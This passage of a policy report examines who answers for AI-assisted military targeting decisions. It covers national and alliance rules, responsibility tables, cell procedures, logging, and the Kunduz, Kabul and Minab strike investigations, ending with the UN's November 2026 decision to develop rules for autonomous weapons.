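That makes a draft law from the Senate Armed Services Committee more important than its mild wording suggests. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the June 2026 text would write the directive's review process into law, putting it outside the board's control. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of its target selection data and logic. The Pentagon would also have to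 collect reports of failures and near misses. However, the office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the House version leaves much more to the Pentagon's discretion. On 5 June, President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

American allies use similar language. JSP 936, the 2024 document that contains Britain's rule on human oversight, requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Under NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, "clear human responsibility shall apply". Australia's policy is more specific about who is accountable. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that AI performs, and a written record of who has delegated what to whom.

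| Rule | Who answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Officials who approve an autonomous weapon, and those who authorise, direct or operate it | Software that only recommends targets |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | One leader for each priority project | Harm done with the finished system |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | A senior officer for responsible AI in each major organisation | Individual strikes, which stay with the chain of command |
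| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Humans | Which humans |
| Australian policy (March 2026) | An Accountable Officer for each AI function | The standard for a commander who uses an ally's tool |
| US Senate draft (June 2026) | Commanders and operators | Suppliers, and whoever sets the pace of strikes |

Australia's approach is the most useful of these to an investigator because it identifies a specific accountable officer. But the officer who answers for a function may be far from the headquarters that uses it. In the 90-second scenario, the software belongs to an ally, and it is unclear whether any Australian would count as its Accountable Officer.

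### A responsibility table for the harbour strike

Before the operation, an army could go further and set out in a table what each person in the chain will know and be able to do. For the harbour strike, the table would have looked like this.

| Role | Information | Control | Authority | Answers to | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Knows the record is three years old | Can recheck and correct it | May edit the record, but not the target list | Head of the database office | Does not know that the building may become a target |
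| Developer | Knows the screen hides dates, but perhaps not how staff use the list | Can show the dates or drop old records | None over targets | The contractor's managers | Affects the risk to civilians with no right to set it |
| Intelligence officer | Sees a score without a date | Can hold back a file | May choose which files go forward | Chief of intelligence | Has authority without information |
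| Legal adviser | Sees ten files without dates | Can object | May advise, but not suspend a strike | Senior military lawyer | Lacks both the date and the right to stop |
| Commander | Sees the same files and hears no objection | Can drop, delay or cancel the strike until launch | May order or refuse it | Superior commander and military courts | Has authority without information |

Showing the intelligence officer the date is the easiest of the changes suggested by the design rule from Flemisch's group, and it would be enough for one person to meet all three conditions for this danger. Commanders may resist giving the legal adviser the right to suspend a strike. Giving the analyst a say over targets would be even harder, because the analyst does not know which buildings are on tonight's list.

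It helps to check such a table by danger as well as by person. For each way a strike could go wrong, such as an old record, wrong coordinates or a crowd in the street, the army can ask whether at least one named person would have the information, control and authority to prevent it. If no one would, the army can close that gap before the operation.

According to the fifth column, the five people answer to five different offices, none of which would examine the whole decision. The table also has no row for whoever connected the old database to the new software, although that person was best placed to notice that the dates would be lost in the transfer. In American practice, the gap could open as early as the purchasing stage. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through an imagined programme to buy targeting AI under the Pentagon's rules for software.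 The programme's manager must follow the department's policy on responsible AI, but the purchasing rules set no fixed point before the main phase of building at which the manager has to show that people will be able to oversee the system.

### Five procedures for a targeting cell

A table written months earlier does not cover what a commander should say when a recommendation appears. The article in The Cove that presents the 90-second scenario therefore includes five draft procedures that Australian units could try in exercises.

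1. **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the origin of its data. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising anything.
2. **Bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if an ally supplied it, if nobody knows where the training data came from, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires fuller records and can trigger a review.
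3. **Second pair of eyes.** A second person with authority must agree if the recommendation comes from an ally or the expected civilian harm is above a set level. The unit decides in advance who that person is and how long they may take.
4. **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five questions: whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target to be lawful, whether the strike is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules allow the strike whatever the ally's standard, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
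5. **Review trigger.** After a strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit records the model, the confidence score, the checks and any flag. Higher headquarters collect these records and use them to improve doctrine.

The legal script would have helped the most in the case of the harbour clinic. It would have required the staff to name their evidence apart from the software, and their only such source was three years old. The second reviewer might never have looked at the case, because the false record kept the estimate of civilian harm low. The bias flag would not have appeared, because its categories cover the model and its training data, not the age of a target's record. A unit that adopts the flag should add a category for the record's age.

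Flags can also become too common to notice. Hegseth wants suppliers to deliver new AI models within 30 days of their public release. For an Australian unit using an American tool updated on that schedule, two of the three reasons for a flag would nearly always apply, because the recommendation would come from an ally and the model would have been updated recently.

The other difficulty is time, because the legal officer in the scenario has only 30 seconds for five questions and their answers, or six seconds each. But the unit can settle the questions about the rules of engagement and the origin of an ally's data before the shift begins, because they do not depend on the target. That leaves ten seconds each for the evidence, the proportionality of the strike and the commander's remaining doubt. If the unit cannot answer these three in time during an exercise, it should not accept such a deadline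 in an operation unless lives depend on it.

The review trigger would work best if investigators also examined a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong building. Investigators who pick 60 strikes at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 10 of the 1,000 hit the wrong building, the chance falls to about 46%, so finding none in a sample of that size cannot rule out a low error rate.

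### Asking staff what they felt responsible for

The Cove also warns that a machine's recommendation can stop an operator from thinking clearly even when the operator follows every procedure. Kate Devitt has designed interview questions that could reveal this. She adds them to the critical decision method, an established technique in which researchers take a person back through a difficult decision step by step.

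Devitt recommends questioning staff before a system goes into service, alongside the usual tests of how well they understood the situation. Staff describe when they felt responsible for the decision, when they did not, and what changed the feeling. They also describe when they felt free to apply their own considerations and when they felt capable of deciding, including whether they had the necessary skills and knowledge.

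In interviews after an exercise based on the harbour case, the officer might say they felt responsible for picking ten files, the adviser for the law, and the commander for the order. If nobody mentions confirming what the building was, the interviewer has found an unassigned check before anyone dies because of it. If the adviser says they were no longer free to object once the commander had spoken, the interviewer has also found a limit on the adviser's authority that an organisation chart wouldn't show.

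Devitt warns against staff feeling too much responsibility as well as too little. Too little may lead them to stop paying attention, and too much may cause moral injury, which is lasting distress over having acted against their own values or served an institution that did. She cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and notes that most pilots do their job without such harm.

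How responsible people felt is weak evidence of what their duties were. The cadets who felt less responsible after an AI system advised them had the same duties as before, and an officer who felt no responsibility may still have been negligent. The interviews are more useful for finding faults in a job than for judging the person who held it. Staff will also be guarded if prosecutors can use their answers, so an army should keep the interviews separate from disciplinary inquiries.

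### What a log must record

Investigators need records that do not depend on memory. A log of the software's calculations would not be enough, because it would leave out what the people around the software saw and did.

| Entry in the log | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Version of the software, its settings and cut-off score | Whether staff used the version that the army had tested |
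| Each source behind the recommendation, and when someone last confirmed it | What the recommendation was based on |
| What each person's screen showed, and which files they opened for how long | What each person knew or could have found out |
| Every objection and automatic warning, with the written reply | Who had a reason to check, and what they did about it |
| Each approval, with a name, a time and the authority for it | Who had the right to decide |
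| The last moment at which someone could have stopped the strike | Whether anyone still had control |
| What the target turned out to be | Whether the recommendation was right |

The version matters more as updates become more frequent, because a test of one version proves little about the next. The Cove raises the question of whether a new version should also require a new legal review. Australia reviews weapons when it acquires them, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, but lawyers still disagree about whether targeting software needs another review each time someone retrains or replaces the model. Davit Khachatryan calls for recurring reviews and for a table of responsibilities within each system's data and logs, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source.

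Lukas Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that software can make decisions easier to trace than ever before, because it can record the information people considered and the options they rejected. But this record is only evidence, and someone still has to use it to question the commander.

Filler also describes a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of procedure let leaders treat violence as technically authorised instead of as their own act. Logs could make this worse, because an inquiry that starts from them will find junior officers first. Software records every click of a junior officer who spent 20 seconds on a file, but the decision that 20 seconds was enough may have been made in a meeting that no software recorded.

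*Who Can Say No?* (2026) addresses the same problem in AI companies, where a product release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. It proposes a record that also covers the earlier decisions and names an owner senior enough that naming them matters. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the outcome must challenge the decision beforehand, and the record must show whether the owner accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge. A serious failure then leads to a public review, which judges the decision by what people knew at the time. People can use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not to defend ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

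These conditions apply to the reported warnings about old intelligence before the war against Iran. If senior commanders had been required to write down why they were going ahead, investigators could now judge their reasons, and the commanders might have thought harder about them. An independent challenger is harder to find in an army than in a company, because the commander influences the careers of nearly everyone in the headquarters. The challenger would probably have to come from outside the headquarters, for example from an inspector general's office.

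### Oversight at three levels

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum proposed a broader scheme in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). They define accountability much as Bovens does. They argue that engineers, the people who work with a weapon, and the institutions above them each exercise a different kind of control, and that accountability needs all three kinds before, during and after the weapon's use. They compared the Dutch armed forces' existing controls with this scheme and found that the controls had gaps when applied to autonomous weapons.

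The scheme also suits decision-support systems. Applied to the harbour strike, it might produce these measures.

| Level | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Test the software on outdated records | Return "unknown" when a record is too old | Preserve the log |
| People and machines together | Assign someone to confirm each building's use | Let any member of staff pause a strike | Interview the staff |
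| Governance | Review the system's legality and put delegations in writing | Have a higher headquarters watch the pace of approvals | Make the commander and the contractor answer to a court or parliament |

An army can fill in every cell of the scheme and still escape accountability, because the scheme shows where oversight should happen but gives no one the power to require it. Before the Minab strike, the Pentagon reportedly had automatic warnings and a procedure for checking intelligence, and Congress had committees to supervise both.

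*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber operations, proposes notifying legislatures about autonomous systems and giving them records of where a force deployed the systems and who authorised their use. Secrecy is the usual reason for withholding such records from legislators, but the paper argues that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified material. A committee with the records could question the person who made the decision without publishing anything that would help an enemy.

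### Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

American forces have investigated three well-known attacks on civilians whom they mistook for something else.

The crew of the gunship that attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the charts of protected sites. Some of the aircraft's communications then failed. The coordinates the crew had received led to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had them on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. When the charity telephoned during the attack, officers took 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the firing had stopped.

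The military admitted within days that it had struck the hospital by mistake. In April 2016 it released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages, which found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military announced that it had punished 16 people, but the journalist Jessica Donati, whom Devitt quotes, counts 12. According to Donati, the charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the 42 deaths and never received an answer. The charity had also asked for an inquiry by an international commission set up under Additional Protocol I, but the governments concerned did not give the required consent.

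On 29 August 2021, a drone crew and its supervisors followed a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing a bomb attack on American troops at the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A missile strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The most senior American officer at first called the strike "righteous". The New York Times published evidence against this account, and a week later the military admitted its mistake.

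The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law and no negligence. He did find a series of errors in which people interpreted everything they saw as confirming the threat. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, though he said a viewer could easily have missed it. He recommended giving someone in each strike cell the job of questioning the others' assumptions. Nobody was disciplined. His full report stayed secret, and parts of a separate investigation became public only in 2023, after the newspaper sued for it.

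The inquiry into Minab has been slower to produce results. It began in March 2026 and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reports that in October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The findings were still secret more than three weeks after the elections on 3 November.

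| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 (to late November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | 157, by the UN mission's count |
| Official admission of a mistake | After 3 days | After 19 days | None from the president; preliminary findings known through the press |
| Official findings | Some people broke the rules of engagement and the law of war | Errors, but no violation of law | Unpublished |
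| Publication | Long redacted report after seven months | Summary after two months, some documents after a lawsuit | Nothing after almost nine months |
| Punishment | Administrative, for 12 to 16 people | None | None announced |

Kunduz comes closest to accountability, because the military both explained in detail what had happened and punished people for it. The Kabul inquiry explained what had happened, but nobody was punished. That can be right if nobody was at fault, but outsiders had to take the inspector general's word for it while his report was secret. In both cases the military was under pressure from organizations that could gather their own evidence. A large medical charity did so in Kunduz, and a newspaper with reporters in the city did so in Kabul. The parents in Minab live in a country that was at war with the United States, and the UN mission that investigated on their behalf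 could not compel American officers to testify.

Protecting intelligence sources or a future prosecution can justify delay, but neither explains why an election should affect the date. The Kunduz report showed that the military can publish findings with the secrets removed. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported that American officials had known within hours that their own forces hit the school. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an interest in the story, so its report needs confirmation. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing its own timeline.

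### The UN decision of November 2026

A country that is the only investigator of its own conduct can choose to publish nothing, which is one argument for international rules. The Center for War Studies' *Map of Practices* (2025) reports that no binding international rules specific to military AI existed as of July 2025. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026).

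The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, but 42 states had jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. It predicts that automated force will fall hardest on the countries least able to build or resist it. A binding treaty would give other states a legal basis for demanding an explanation, but only from countries that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons may stay out.

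The experts will also have to decide how far to go beyond the 2019 principle that humans remain responsible and machines cannot be. A useful text would require states to name the responsible people before using a weapon, keep the records an investigator needs, and publish the findings of any investigation. States could accept these requirements even if they never agree on which weapons to ban.

The November decision concerns only autonomous weapons. Rules limited to those weapons would not cover decision-support systems, such as software that puts a building on a target list, if people then fire the cruise missile that hits it. Human Rights Watch prepared a briefing on the wider military use of AI, including its role in choosing targets and weighing civilian harm, for informal UN exchanges in June 2026.
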